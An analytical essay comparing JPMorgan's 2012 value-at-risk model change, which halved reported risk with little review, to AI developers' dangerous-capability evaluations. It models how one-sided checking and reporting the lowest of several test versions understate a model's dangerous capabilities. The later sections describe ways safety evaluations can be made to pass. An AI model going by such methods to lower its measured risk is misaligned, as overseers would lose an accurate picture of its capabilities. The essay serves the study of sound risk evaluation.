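# Unequal scrutiny of changes that lower reported risk: JPMorgan's 2012 value-at-risk model and AI safety evaluation

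## Risk models, AI safety evaluations and what unequal scrutiny means

Banks and AI developers both make decisions based on measured risk. A bank estimates how much a portfolio could lose and sets a cap on that estimate. An AI developer tests whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into well-defended computers, and adds protections or delays the release if the measured risk is too high. Both usually build and revise their own measuring tools, and benefit when the measured risk is low.

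Unequal scrutiny means checking a revision to a risk model or safety test more or less thoroughly depending on whether it raises or lowers reported risk, the figure that the model or test produces. A well-known example dates from January 2012, when JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for one of its trading portfolios. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later found that the model made the portfolio look half as risky as before.

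### Risk figures and limits in a bank

A risk model takes in data such as prices and positions, applies statistical assumptions and returns an estimate. Value at risk, or VaR, estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. A trading unit with a one-day 95% VaR of $66 million expects to lose more than $66 million on about one trading day in twenty, or twelve to thirteen days a year. The loss on one of those days could be $70 million or $700 million, and nobody could tell which from the VaR.

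One way to estimate VaR is historical simulation. Analysts calculate what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each trading day of the past year, then base the estimate on the worst results. A bank examiner told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that JPMorgan's version averaged the worst 33 of the previous 264 days. Every step leaves room for judgement, such as how far back to look, which risks to include and how to price something that rarely trades. A quiet year in the data lowers the VaR even if the portfolio has not changed.

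A limit is the level of reported risk above which a unit must act, for example by selling positions or buying others that offset them. Risk staff compare the reported figure with the limit every day and report breaches to more senior staff. At JPMorgan, breaches of the bank-wide VaR limit were reported to the chief executive. Managers can order the unit back under its limit or raise the limit temporarily. Because the reported figure affects how much traders may hold, they have a strong interest in how the model calculates it.

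Validation is meant to protect the bank from that interest. People who did not build the model and do not gain from its result review it, normally before the bank relies on it and again after any material change. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out how American banks should do this. Reviewers need a reason to object, enough skill to follow the mathematics, and enough authority to get their findings acted on. They examine the model's reasoning and data, monitor it in use and compare its output with actual outcomes. If they find severe flaws, the bank should reject the model.

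Backtesting compares a model's past predictions with what then happened. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR on about 12 or 13 days. If the days are independent, any count from about 6 to 19 is unremarkable. A count of 30 would mean that the model understates losses. With a correct model, a count of zero would happen by chance about three times in a million, so a year with none is good evidence that the model overstates losses.

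Backtesting is slow to expose a bad model. If a new model sets VaR so low that losses exceed it on one day in ten instead of one in twenty, the first month would have about two such days instead of one, and no reviewer could tell that from luck. Reviewers can run the model over older data, but its builders may have tuned it on the same period, which is why the Federal Reserve and OCC asked for data that the builders had not used.

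A parallel run helps with the delay. The bank runs the old and new models side by side for a period and explains the differences. Both models value the same portfolio on the same day, so any gap between their figures must come from the models, and it is visible from the first day. Investigators for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations heard that JPMorgan normally ran models in parallel for several months. Reviewers can see how far the two models disagree, but they still need an explanation, and eventually outcomes, to know which is more accurate.

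In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 document. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps independent challenge and backtesting as sound practice but excludes generative AI from its scope.

### The corresponding chain at an AI developer

A safety framework is an AI developer's counterpart to the bank's system of limits. It is a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards or decisions. Developers began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but now they also have legal reasons to do so. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the document that California's frontier AI law requires and as the public summary of the company's safety policy under the European Union's code of practice.

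The chain starts with a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Developers' own staff run most of these evaluations, sometimes with outside specialists. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates possible danger. For biological weapons, the questions cover every stage from the first idea to the release of an agent, including how to fix failed laboratory work. If the automated results leave doubt, slower and more expensive studies can follow, such as laboratory trials or attacks on the model by human experts.

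A score depends heavily on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or training to bring out a model's best performance. A model that refuses to answer, or that gets one attempt without any tools, will look safer than it is. OpenAI therefore prescribes testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at the strongest available settings, and treats the score as a lower bound on what others may later extract. But Anthropic (2026) records in its framework's change log that in 2024 some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

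The next step is the comparison with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires action. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. "Critical" abilities make a new kind of severe harm possible and require safeguards while the model is still in development.

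At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts write the risk assessment, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what to do in response. They then inform the board and a separate oversight trust. Neither company requires outside review for every release, so people with no stake in the result have a smaller guaranteed role than they do at a bank. Anthropic must arrange a full outside review when a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits important information, or when the trust asks for a review. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators for models that it thinks warrant deeper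 testing, when this is "available and feasible".

The last link is the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests when it releases the model. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its released models.

OpenAI went through the whole chain in the late summer of 2026 with its model Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that after several days of tests the company could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it was pausing any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. In further tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold and that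 OpenAI judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. The test results did lead OpenAI to restrict its own work, but OpenAI also made the key judgements itself, including those about the test results and the adequacy of the safeguards.

A bank can compare its result with its one-day VaR after every trading day, which gives it a record of about 250 comparisons a year. No AI developer can build such a record for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The developer therefore has to judge a change of test mostly by argument and by comparison with other tests.

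### Where a change can lower reported risk

A risk-lowering change is a change of model, test, limit or threshold that makes reported risk smaller or easier to accept, whether or not the actual danger has shrunk. A risk-raising change does the opposite. Either kind can alter the measurement, the limit or threshold, or the consequence of crossing it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Bank | AI developer |
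|---|---|---|
| Starting point | VaR is $66 million against a limit of $60 million, so the unit must sell at once | The model scores 80% on a test with a threshold of 75%, so release waits for stronger safeguards |
| Change to the measurement | A new model puts VaR at $50 million | On a new test the model scores 60% |
| Change to the limit or threshold | The bank raises the limit to $70 million | The developer raises the threshold to 85% |
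| Change to the consequence | The unit gets three months to sell | The developer releases the model and monitors its use |

In every row, the traders hold the same portfolio and the AI model has the same abilities. Each change removes the immediate pressure, but an outsider could notice some changes more easily than others. Anyone with access can compare a raised limit with the old one, whereas a new measurement leaves the limit unchanged and puts the unit well below it.

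Changes to the consequence are also easy to overlook because they may be in the small print. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. This narrowed the required protection without changing the capability that triggered the standard.

A change that lowers reported risk can still be right. A bank whose losses have not exceeded its 95% VaR for a year probably should replace the model, and the replacement will report less risk. AI tests can also err on the high side. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training. The company built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Moving from a contaminated test to a clean one will usually lower the score, as it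 should, although Astra still far outperformed its predecessor on the new version. Exaggerating risk also does harm, and the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users may start to discount a model's output if it is excessively conservative.

The fact that a change lowers reported risk therefore doesn't show that it was poorly checked. Even a hundred such changes would be weak evidence, because if most of the changes a bank approves lower reported risk, its checking may be lax or its old models may have been too cautious.

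### Four claims

The worry about unequal scrutiny bundles together four claims, and each could be true while the next is false.

1. **People check unwelcome figures harder than welcome ones.** American bank regulators once took this for granted, at least for the business managers who use a model. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote in 2011 that challenges from users "tend to be asymmetric", because people seldom dispute a result that favours them. The sentence is missing from the Federal Reserve's 2026 text. It also concerned users only, and validators, whose job is to object, may behave differently.

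2. **The habit pushes reported risk below actual risk.** This takes more than a difference in effort. The extra checking has to find errors that lighter checking misses, and nothing later on, such as backtesting, may put the balance right. Where the existing models overstate risk, one-sided checking could even bring the figure nearer the truth for a while, by accident.

3. **AI developers are exposed to the same bias.** The incentive looks similar, since a high score can delay a product. But developers also publish much of their testing, and some may benefit from a reputation for caution or from advertising how capable a model is. Evidence from banks cannot settle how these pressures add up.

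4. **A validation rule can counter it.** Such a rule might demand the same checks in both directions, or extra checks for risk-lowering changes. Extra checks also delay the corrections that are right, and a reviewer who answers to the people waiting for the lower number may simply wave it through with more paperwork.

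## The case: JPMorgan's value-at-risk change of January 2012

The change concerned JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion and invested the deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office also ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of credit derivatives. These contracts work much like insurance on debt. One side pays a regular premium, and the other pays out if the borrowers default. The traders bought this protection on some debt and sold it on other debt. The portfolio's net notional value, roughly the amount of debt the contracts covered, grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011.

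### From the breach to the new model

In the first weeks of January 2012 the traders bought much more protection, and the unit's VaR rose. On 9 January it was $88 million, against a limit of $95 million, and the VaR for the whole bank was $123 million, against a limit of $125 million. A week later both exceeded their limits, and the bank stayed over its limit for four days in a row.

According to a slide among the hearing exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a JPMorgan unit over its limit had to start cutting its positions at once unless everyone who had granted or received the limit agreed to an exception.

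On 20 January, Irvin Goldman, who had become the unit's chief risk officer that month, wrote to his superior that the most important step toward lowering the portfolio's VaR was a new model, which would reduce it by 44%, to $57 million. He also mentioned offsetting trades, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could find no significant action to reduce the VaR other than the change of model.

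Three days later Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, when they expected the new model to be ready. The request they received included the 44% figure. Dimon told the Subcommittee that he could normally settle such requests in seconds, on the advice of his risk staff. The unit got its own temporary limit of $105 million and exceeded it within days.

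On 30 January the Model Review Group, the bank's validators, approved the new model, and the bank applied it to the positions of 27 January. This reduced the unit's VaR for that day from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach.

### The missing checks

Nobody hid the fall. Staff had announced it to senior managers in advance, and the bank had even sent copies of the emails to its supervisor, the OCC, which asked no questions either. (The OCC did not have to approve models that a bank used only for internal limits.) But the reviewers left out most of the work that would have tested whether the lower figure was right:

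- They did not run the two models in parallel for the usual several months. A Task Force that JPMorgan set up after the losses found that they had not compared the two models' results at all.
- They did only limited backtesting, because the unit lacked the data for more. A bank representative told Senate staff that the question "touched a nerve".
- They found mathematical and operational problems and asked the developers for action plans, but nobody set dates, and the unit never completed the plans. One problem was that staff had to copy data by hand between spreadsheets every day.
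- They did not ask why the new figure was so much lower, or at least the Subcommittee found no sign that they did.

The last omission is the hardest to excuse, because the model's developer had expected it to raise VaR. Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the unit's traders, had never built a VaR model before. In October 2011 he and a colleague described the method in a paper on a related model, from which he derived the new one. They called the method "decidedly conservative" and wrote that its features generally led to higher VaR. Hagan later told the Subcommittee that his model usually came out about 20% lower than the old one. He could not say exactly why, since he had never fully understood the old model. He mouthed the word "wow" when investigators told him that the figure had halved on the first day.

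A parallel run would also have raised the question of whether the latest trades were adding or removing risk. In late January the unit's risk officer in London compared the two models on the same positions. For 26 January, the old model showed the portfolio's VaR rising by $3 million, to $107.6 million, while the new model showed it falling by $1.3 million, to $69.5 million. By then the traders were adding large positions that sold protection, and the officer noted that each extra billion dollars of one such position raised the old VaR by about $1 million. Whether the trades were adding risk was central to understanding the portfolio, but the officer's email presented the lower figure as good news about the limit.

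The figures below show what reviewers would have seen if they had kept both models running. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* gives the first-quarter figures, which are the bank's original number and its later restatement.

| Positions | Old model | New model | New model lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, 26 January | $107.6 million | $69.5 million | 35% |
| Whole unit, 27 January | $132 million | $66 million | 50% |
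| Whole unit, first quarter | $129 million | $67 million | 48% |
| Whole unit, 6 April | $192 million | $68 million | 65% |

Between late January and early April the old figure for the unit rose by $60 million and the new one by $2 million.

The Task Force partly blamed pressure on the reviewers for the model's approval. *How JPMorgan lost over $4B* (2013), a blog post, quotes this part of its report. In the second half of January, two of the unit's market risk staff regularly asked the reviewers about their progress. Javier Martin-Artajo, the head of credit trading and Hagan's boss, told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends" in validation. The Task Force saw "some evidence" that the reviewers sped up as a result, and thought they may have been more willing to overlook the operational flaws. In one email, bank and unit staff agreed to start using the model before the review was complete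 if the January tests looked all right.

The Task Force was the bank investigating itself. Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Fortune (2013) that hiring outside law firms did not make such a review unbiased while JPMorgan employees directed it. A footnote in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced the report, concedes that regulators might reach different conclusions. Still, the finding that the bank's own validators gave way to traders deserves some weight, because a bank has little reason to invent that charge. The finding is also cautious, since it concerns operational flaws and does not conclude that the reviewers would have been stricter with a model that raised VaR.

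### The limit that stayed where it was

Halving the reported figure makes a limit about twice as loose unless someone also lowers the limit. When the new model came in, someone at JPMorgan recommended cutting the unit's limit from $95 million to $70 million, but the bank did not do so. Ina Drew, who ran the unit, told the Subcommittee that "everything can't happen at once". The bank said it kept the old limit because the unit was already reviewing all its limits. At the end of March, the unit's risk committee looked at a proposed new set of limits and planned several more weeks of discussion.

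Even a limit of $70 million would have been generous, because a cut in proportion to the fall in VaR would have brought the limit to about $48 million. The unit's VaR, at $66 million, would still have been in breach. A looser limit is defensible if the old model exaggerated risk, but somebody has to decide how much loosening the evidence supports. The unit got $29 million of new room because nobody made that decision. The OCC's examiner at the bank said he would have expected JPMorgan to recalibrate the limit after such a large fall.

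The traders used the extra room under the VaR limit to expand the portfolio, whose net notional value tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion by the end of March. The unit never breached the limit again. Notional value is a crude guide to risk, because protection bought and protection sold partly cancel out, but two statements also link the added risk to the model. Bruno Iksil, the trader in charge of the portfolio, wrote in March that the need to reduce VaR and a related capital figure had kept him from taking as much risk as he wanted. Dimon testified to Congress that the new model had "allowed them to take more risk". Under the old model, the unit would have been over its own limit continuously from mid-January, and in each month from February to May it would also have exceeded the limit for the entire bank.

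### The case for the new model

JPMorgan was already developing the model before the breach. The bank told the Subcommittee that the work went back more than a year, and Hagan had finished designing the model by the end of November. In January, the bank began to hurry the work. It said it had undertaken the project because the old model was too conservative and new international capital rules required better models.

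The second reason is partly right. The rules required new VaR calculations, but at 99% confidence over ten days. The daily 95% figure, which the bank compared with its limits, was a by-product. Hagan also told the Subcommittee that his instructions were to produce lower capital figures. A plan that Martin-Artajo sent to Drew in December aimed to cut the unit's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion. More than half of that was to come from changing models, though VaR accounted for only $0.5 billion. A person can want a lower number and still sincerely believe it is more accurate. The Subcommittee accepted that the traders thought the existing models exaggerated their risk, and even the designer of the old VaR model supported the new one.

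They had some evidence for it. Hagan pointed out that the bank had not lost more than its 95% VaR on any day in the previous year. If the model were correct and the days independent, the chance of that would be about three in a million (0.95 to the power 250), so the evidence looks overwhelming.

It is weaker than it looks, because days in financial markets are not independent. Losses tend to cluster. The portfolio, for example, lost money on every one of the last nine trading days of January 2012. In the extreme case where all five days of a trading week exceed VaR together or not at all, a year contains about 50 independent trials instead of 250, and the chance of a year with no losses above VaR rises to 0.95 to the power 50, or nearly 8%. The model also drew on the previous twelve months, so if a quiet year follows a rough one, VaR will look too high until the rough days drop out of the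 data, though it may be about right again when trouble returns. Finally, Hagan was talking about the whole bank, whose total VaR could have been too high because of another unit's model.

Even if the old model did overstate the portfolio's risk, a year without breaches could not show by how much, and a 10% cut needs different evidence from a 50% cut. A reviewer could have counted the days in the past year on which the unit lost more than half its VaR. About a dozen such days would have supported the halving, while forty would have ruled it out.

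Later events do not settle the matter. On 10 April the portfolio lost about $400 million, six times the unit's VaR a few days earlier under the new model and twice the figure under the old one. But a single large loss does not show that a VaR model is wrong, and by then the portfolio was far larger than the one either model was built on.

In May 2012 JPMorgan dropped the new model and went back to the old one. In September it adopted a third, which again produced a lower VaR. Bank officials said the change cut the whole bank's VaR by 20%. A Bloomberg story excerpted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) reported a 24% fall, to $115 million, which is consistent with the average reduction of $36 million in the bank's filing. The Subcommittee saw an "ongoing pattern" of lowering VaR by changing the model. I don't think the September change alone supports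 that reading. The bank was then under several investigations and had good reason to check the model carefully, so the lower figure might equally mean that the old model had been too conservative.

### A measure that rose

In the same weeks, another measure of the portfolio's risk rose. The Comprehensive Risk Measure, which the new capital rules had introduced, estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year in badly stressed markets, at 99% confidence. It was just under $2 billion on 4 January and $3.2 billion two weeks later. Technical problems then stopped the calculations for five weeks. When they resumed, the measure was $6.3 billion for the positions held on 22 February.

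Peter Weiland, the unit's senior market risk officer, received the result on 2 March. He replied that a loss of $6 billion in a year would be "very difficult for us to imagine", and told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked "like garbage". Within a week, Hagan had called the model's mathematics "madness", and C.S. Venkatakrishnan, the bank's head of model risk, had discussed the model with Martin-Artajo in London and sent Drew a written explanation. Venkatakrishnan wrote that his model had not changed and that the $33 billion of positions the unit had added accounted for the whole increase. Martin-Artajo disputed that too. Later in March, Hagan proposed dividing the positions between two capital calculations in whichever way gave the lowest total, and the bank let him do so for positions it already held.

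The figure that doubled met a challenge on the day it arrived, an attack on its mathematics and a written account of its cause, while the VaR that halved met none of these. The people who attacked the high figure were traders and the unit's own risk staff, all of whom used the number or worked beside people who did. Venkatakrishnan, whose department was responsible for models, defended the high figure. This is good evidence that users challenge unwelcome figures harder, but much weaker evidence about validators. The two changes also had different causes, since a new model lowered the VaR and new positions raised the other measure.

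The emails about VaR allow a closer comparison, because they concern one measure and many of the same managers. While VaR was rising, Drew asked for a breakdown, Weiland queried the cause, and Goldman demanded to know how and when the unit would end the breach. On 28 January the bank's former chief risk officer asked, "Why is the CIO VAR so elevated?" Two days later the figure halved, and the Subcommittee found no corresponding question about why it was so low. Part of this difference would arise even among disinterested managers, because the bank's system sends notices only for breaches, which go to the chief executive.

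The questions about the rise had little effect, though, and nobody made the traders sell. A third measure, of the portfolio's sensitivity to small changes in the price of protection, was over its limit from early January until May, and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. Managers refused to raise that limit but let the breach continue, and finally retired it as no longer valid.

The $6.3 billion figure correctly showed in early March that a loss of billions was possible and that the new positions had increased the potential loss. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion, but the figure was not a forecast of that loss. It estimated the loss in a severe year for the positions held in late February, and the traders made further very large trades in the second half of March. The actual losses also included the cost of getting out of positions so big that they moved the market. Even a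 close match would not be a success for the measure in the ordinary sense, because a loss at the 99% level should happen about once in a hundred years, and this one happened in the first year.

### Kwak's counterfactual

After the losses, the Model Review Group re-examined the spreadsheets and found more errors. Hagan had meant to calculate the relative change in a rate by dividing the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. Because the sum is twice the average, this halved every calculated change, so a rise from 100 to 110 counted as 4.8% instead of 9.5%.

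The Task Force thought that this error had probably lowered the VaR, but could not tell by how much, when the error had entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every contract. It did not conclude that the error explained why the VaR halved. Other flaws also tended to lower the VaR. For example, some contracts traded so rarely that their prices stayed the same for days, which the model treated as low volatility. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019) also attributes the return to the old model to poor implementation.

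In February 2013 James Kwak, in *The Importance of Excel*, asked what would have happened if the mistake had gone the other way and doubled the estimate of volatility. He argued that VaR would have been higher, the unit could not have placed such large bets, and its quantitative staff would have gone through the model to find out why and caught the error. Errors that lower VaR, he wrote, "slip through the cracks". He therefore expected VaR to be systematically too low, by an unknown amount.

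The first half of this is very plausible. In January the old model did constrain the traders, and they did challenge it. Whether they would have found the mistake is less certain. They fought the old VaR model and the Comprehensive Risk Measure for months, and the record contains no error that they found in either. They argued that the numbers were unreasonable and tried to replace the models or change their inputs. Kwak is probably right about this particular error, since a wrong divisor is easier to find than a debatable assumption, but traders can press for a lower number without looking for mistakes.

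Some errors that lowered VaR did come to light quickly. On 10 April a spreadsheet mistake left the day's $400 million loss out of the VaR calculation. Staff in the investment bank noticed first, and the unit corrected it promptly. A week later the unit's London risk officer reported that a data problem had understated VaR by about $10 million for five days. Newspapers had been writing about the trades since 6 April, and a missing loss of $400 million is hard to overlook. The response to the 10 April mistake supports Kwak more than its discovery counts against him. According to the Task Force passage in *How JPMorgan lost over $4B*, staff regarded the mistake as a one-off and looked no further, and the wrong divisor stayed in place.

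### Other explanations for the weak review

A rival explanation is that JPMorgan checked this unit poorly whether a change raised or lowered reported risk. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale D* (Metrick, 2019) reports the Task Force's conclusion that senior managers scrutinized the unit less than the businesses that served clients. The unit had no chief risk officer before January 2012, and its risk committee met three times in 2011. In November 2012 the OCC found that the bank was using several VaR models without proper internal review. If reviewers generally approved models without checking them properly, the January approval is weak evidence that they were more lenient with changes that lowered reported risk.

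General laxity does not explain everything, because the same thinly supervised unit found plenty of time and mathematical skill to contest figures it disliked. Haste isn't a fully separate explanation, since the direction of the change helped to cause it. The reviewers had a deadline at the end of January because the temporary limit expired then and the new model would end the breach. A model that doubled VaR would not have ended the breach, and no trader would have been pressing for it by Monday.

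Separating the two explanations would require seeing how the Model Review Group handled a model that doubled the unit's VaR and had the same untidy spreadsheets and thin backtesting. Nobody observed such a case. The reviewers might have approved that model just as carelessly, leaving the traders to object. The fault would then lie with the users' pressure and the one-way alarms, and stricter validators alone would not have fixed it.

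Dimon told the Subcommittee that JPMorgan had hundreds of VaR models. The Senate examined this one in detail because the portfolio lost more than $6 billion. An equally careless change that lowered VaR in a portfolio that later made money would have left no such record. The case therefore shows that a large bank with a strong reputation for risk management could halve a reported risk without asking why, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

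## Theory: how one-sided checking lowers reported risk

The JPMorgan record cannot show whether the bank's reviewers would have treated a rise in VaR more strictly than a fall. But when reviewers do check increases more strictly, errors that lower reported risk are more likely to survive review than errors that raise it. Reported risk then drifts down, even if every reviewer is honest.

### Honest reviewers, uneven results

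Suppose that each revision of a risk model contains one error, which moves reported risk up or down by a percentage d with equal chance. Reviewers catch an error that raises reported risk with probability a and an error that lowers it with probability b, and they fully correct whatever they catch. Half the errors push the figure up and a share 1 − a of those survive, which adds d(1 − a)/2 to the average. The other half take away d(1 − b)/2. The average surviving error is therefore

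−d(a − b)/2

With d = 20%, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, this comes to −6% per revision. Out of 100 revisions:

| | Errors that raise reported risk | Errors that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 50 | 50 |
| Caught and corrected | 45 | 15 |
| Surviving | 5 | 35 |
| Effect on the average | +1% | −7% |

If a and b are equal, the average error is zero, even if both are low and many individual figures are badly wrong. Kwak expected VaR to be biased but could not estimate by how much. The formula gives the size of that bias, but only if a, b and d are known.

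Uneven checking can look like an improvement to the reviewers because it makes a single revision more accurate. If they caught only 30% of errors in both directions, 70 in 100 would remain, compared with 40 when they check high figures more closely. Over repeated revisions, however, errors in both directions partly cancel, while errors in one direction accumulate. If errors simply add up across revisions and the total is judged by its average square, one-sided checking does better than equally lax checking for four revisions and worse from the fifth.

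Real errors vary in size. If they follow a bell curve centred on zero, and reviewers correct every error that raises reported risk but none that lowers it, half the revisions end up with no error. The other half understate risk by an average of 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of the typical size of the errors), so the average understatement across all revisions is about 0.4 standard deviations. If reviewers instead correct a fraction a of the errors that raise reported risk and a fraction b of those that lower it, the average understatement is about 0.4 × (a − b) standard deviations.

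Barlow's *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes one-sided checking among physicists. Experimenters whose result disagrees with accepted theory look for a bug, usually find one, and keep fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. They then stop, although other bugs may remain. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* gives the example of Nichols and Hull, whose measurement of the pressure of light matched the theory to within 1%. Other physicists later found several mathematical errors, and correcting them widened the gap to 10%. Jeng thinks Nichols and Hull would have checked more carefully if the errors had moved their result away from the theory, which is plausible but impossible to test now.

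Jeng also cites a 1978 review by Rosenthal of about 140,000 observations from 21 psychology studies, in which roughly two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis. If the errors began evenly split, the observers missed favourable ones twice as often as unfavourable ones, but they may instead have made more favourable errors. In the table's example, seven of every eight surviving errors lower reported risk, which is a much more lopsided split. With b still at 0.3 and Rosenthal's ratio of two to one, a would be 0.65 and the bias 3.5% per revision.

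Some physicists doubt that the problem is real in their field. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that sudden jumps in the measured values of four quantities are not evidence of bias, because they coincided with much more accurate methods. It also objects to the usual remedy, in which experimenters hide the result from themselves until the analysis is finished, because this can make systematic errors harder to find. The objection also applies to risk models, since hiding the new VaR from reviewers to stop them favouring a low figure would also have stopped them asking why it had halved.

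### Ten revisions in a row

The long-run error in reported risk depends on whether each new model inherits the errors of the last. If the bank builds each model from scratch, reported risk stays about 6% too low. If each revision keeps the earlier errors, the bias compounds, and after ten revisions reported risk averages about 54% of its proper level (0.94^10). With a bias of 3.5% per revision, it would average 70%.

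A bank's backtests should interrupt this drift. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, a revision that makes a 95% VaR 6% too low produces about 15 days a year with losses above VaR instead of 12 or 13, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. After three such revisions the expected count is 21 or 22, which is outside the ordinary range, and after ten it is about 47. A bank that backtests properly would probably notice long before its reported risk had halved. An AI developer has no such count for severe harm, so a drift of the same size could continue for longer.

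### Proposals selected for their result

The formula assumes that errors are equally likely to raise or lower reported risk. That is doubtful when the people who want a lower number choose which changes to propose. A trading unit might draft several new models, drop those that raise its VaR and submit the one that lowers it, while sincerely believing that the model it submits is sound.

Suppose that 80% of the erroneous changes lower reported risk, and that reviewers catch 70% of errors in both directions. Of 100 errors, they miss 24 that lower reported risk and six that raise it. With d at 20%, the average bias is −3.6%, even though the reviewers were even-handed. To remove it, they would have to miss only six of the 80 errors that lower reported risk. That is a miss rate of 7.5%, a quarter of the rate for the other errors, so b would have to be 0.925. The extra errors are also likely to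 take more work to catch, because reviewers tend to find the easy ones first.

Selection can bias the reported risk even when nobody changes the model. Traders who look for positions with low reported risk will tend to choose ones whose risk the model understates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) measured a similar effect in a simulated scheme that matched refugees with cities to raise employment. No matching could beat chance in the simulation, yet the usual method, which uses a model to estimate what would have happened under other matchings, showed gains of around 60%. Accurate models and separate data for choosing and evaluating the scheme did not reliably remove the bias. A risk model that backtests well on average may therefore still understate the risk of a portfolio that traders chose using its figures.

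### Revising a test until it passes

Suppose an AI developer writes five versions of a dangerous-capability evaluation, all unbiased and equally noisy, and reports the lowest score. On average, this score is 1.16 standard deviations below the true value.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the opposite case, in which people choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, or at best correct. This is because it is at least as high as the best option's estimate, which is right on average, and the chosen option cannot be worth more than the best one. Their table, reproduced in Ben-Haim's (2019) *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives an expected disappointment of 0.56 standard deviations for two equally good options, 1.16 for five and 1.54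 for ten.

A developer might instead stop testing at the first acceptable score. A model whose true score is one standard deviation above the threshold should fail, but it would pass a single test about 16% of the time. With up to five independent versions of the test, it would pass 58% of the time, and the passing score would be on average 1.5 standard deviations too low. If the developer averaged all five scores, the model would pass only about 1% of the time.

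In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated the same problem with many models and one test. They took 100 candidate updates, all slightly worse than the rules allowed, and a test that would wrongly approve any one of them at most 5% of the time. A developer who released any candidate that passed would release a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Making the test stricter in proportion to the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. In practice, developers also adapt later candidates to earlier results on the same test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) lists this as a separate source of wrong approvals.

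One-sided checking can happen without bad faith. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that computers can compare meanings, and found that most models' published scores were above their median score across plausible prompts. The developers may simply have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development. They wanted high scores, but a developer waiting to release a model would want a low score on a dangerous-capability test.

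A developer can gain more from such choices when the test is noisier. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives the expected gain as the standard deviation of that noise multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of versions and is about two for 27 versions. On one safety benchmark, the choice of AI model that graded the answers accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. A developer free to pick the grader could therefore shift that score much more than one who could only reword prompts. Using three graders and three prompts cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

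Selection inflates results less when the options' true values differ, because the lowest score more often belongs to the option with the lowest true value. For three options one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction puts the effect at 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 when the true values are equal. Their original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which they missed until a consultant pointed it out, even though it weakened their own argument. In a safety test, a real difference between versions offers little reassurance. One version may score lower because its elicitation is weaker, and choosing it understates the model's ability even if chance plays no part.

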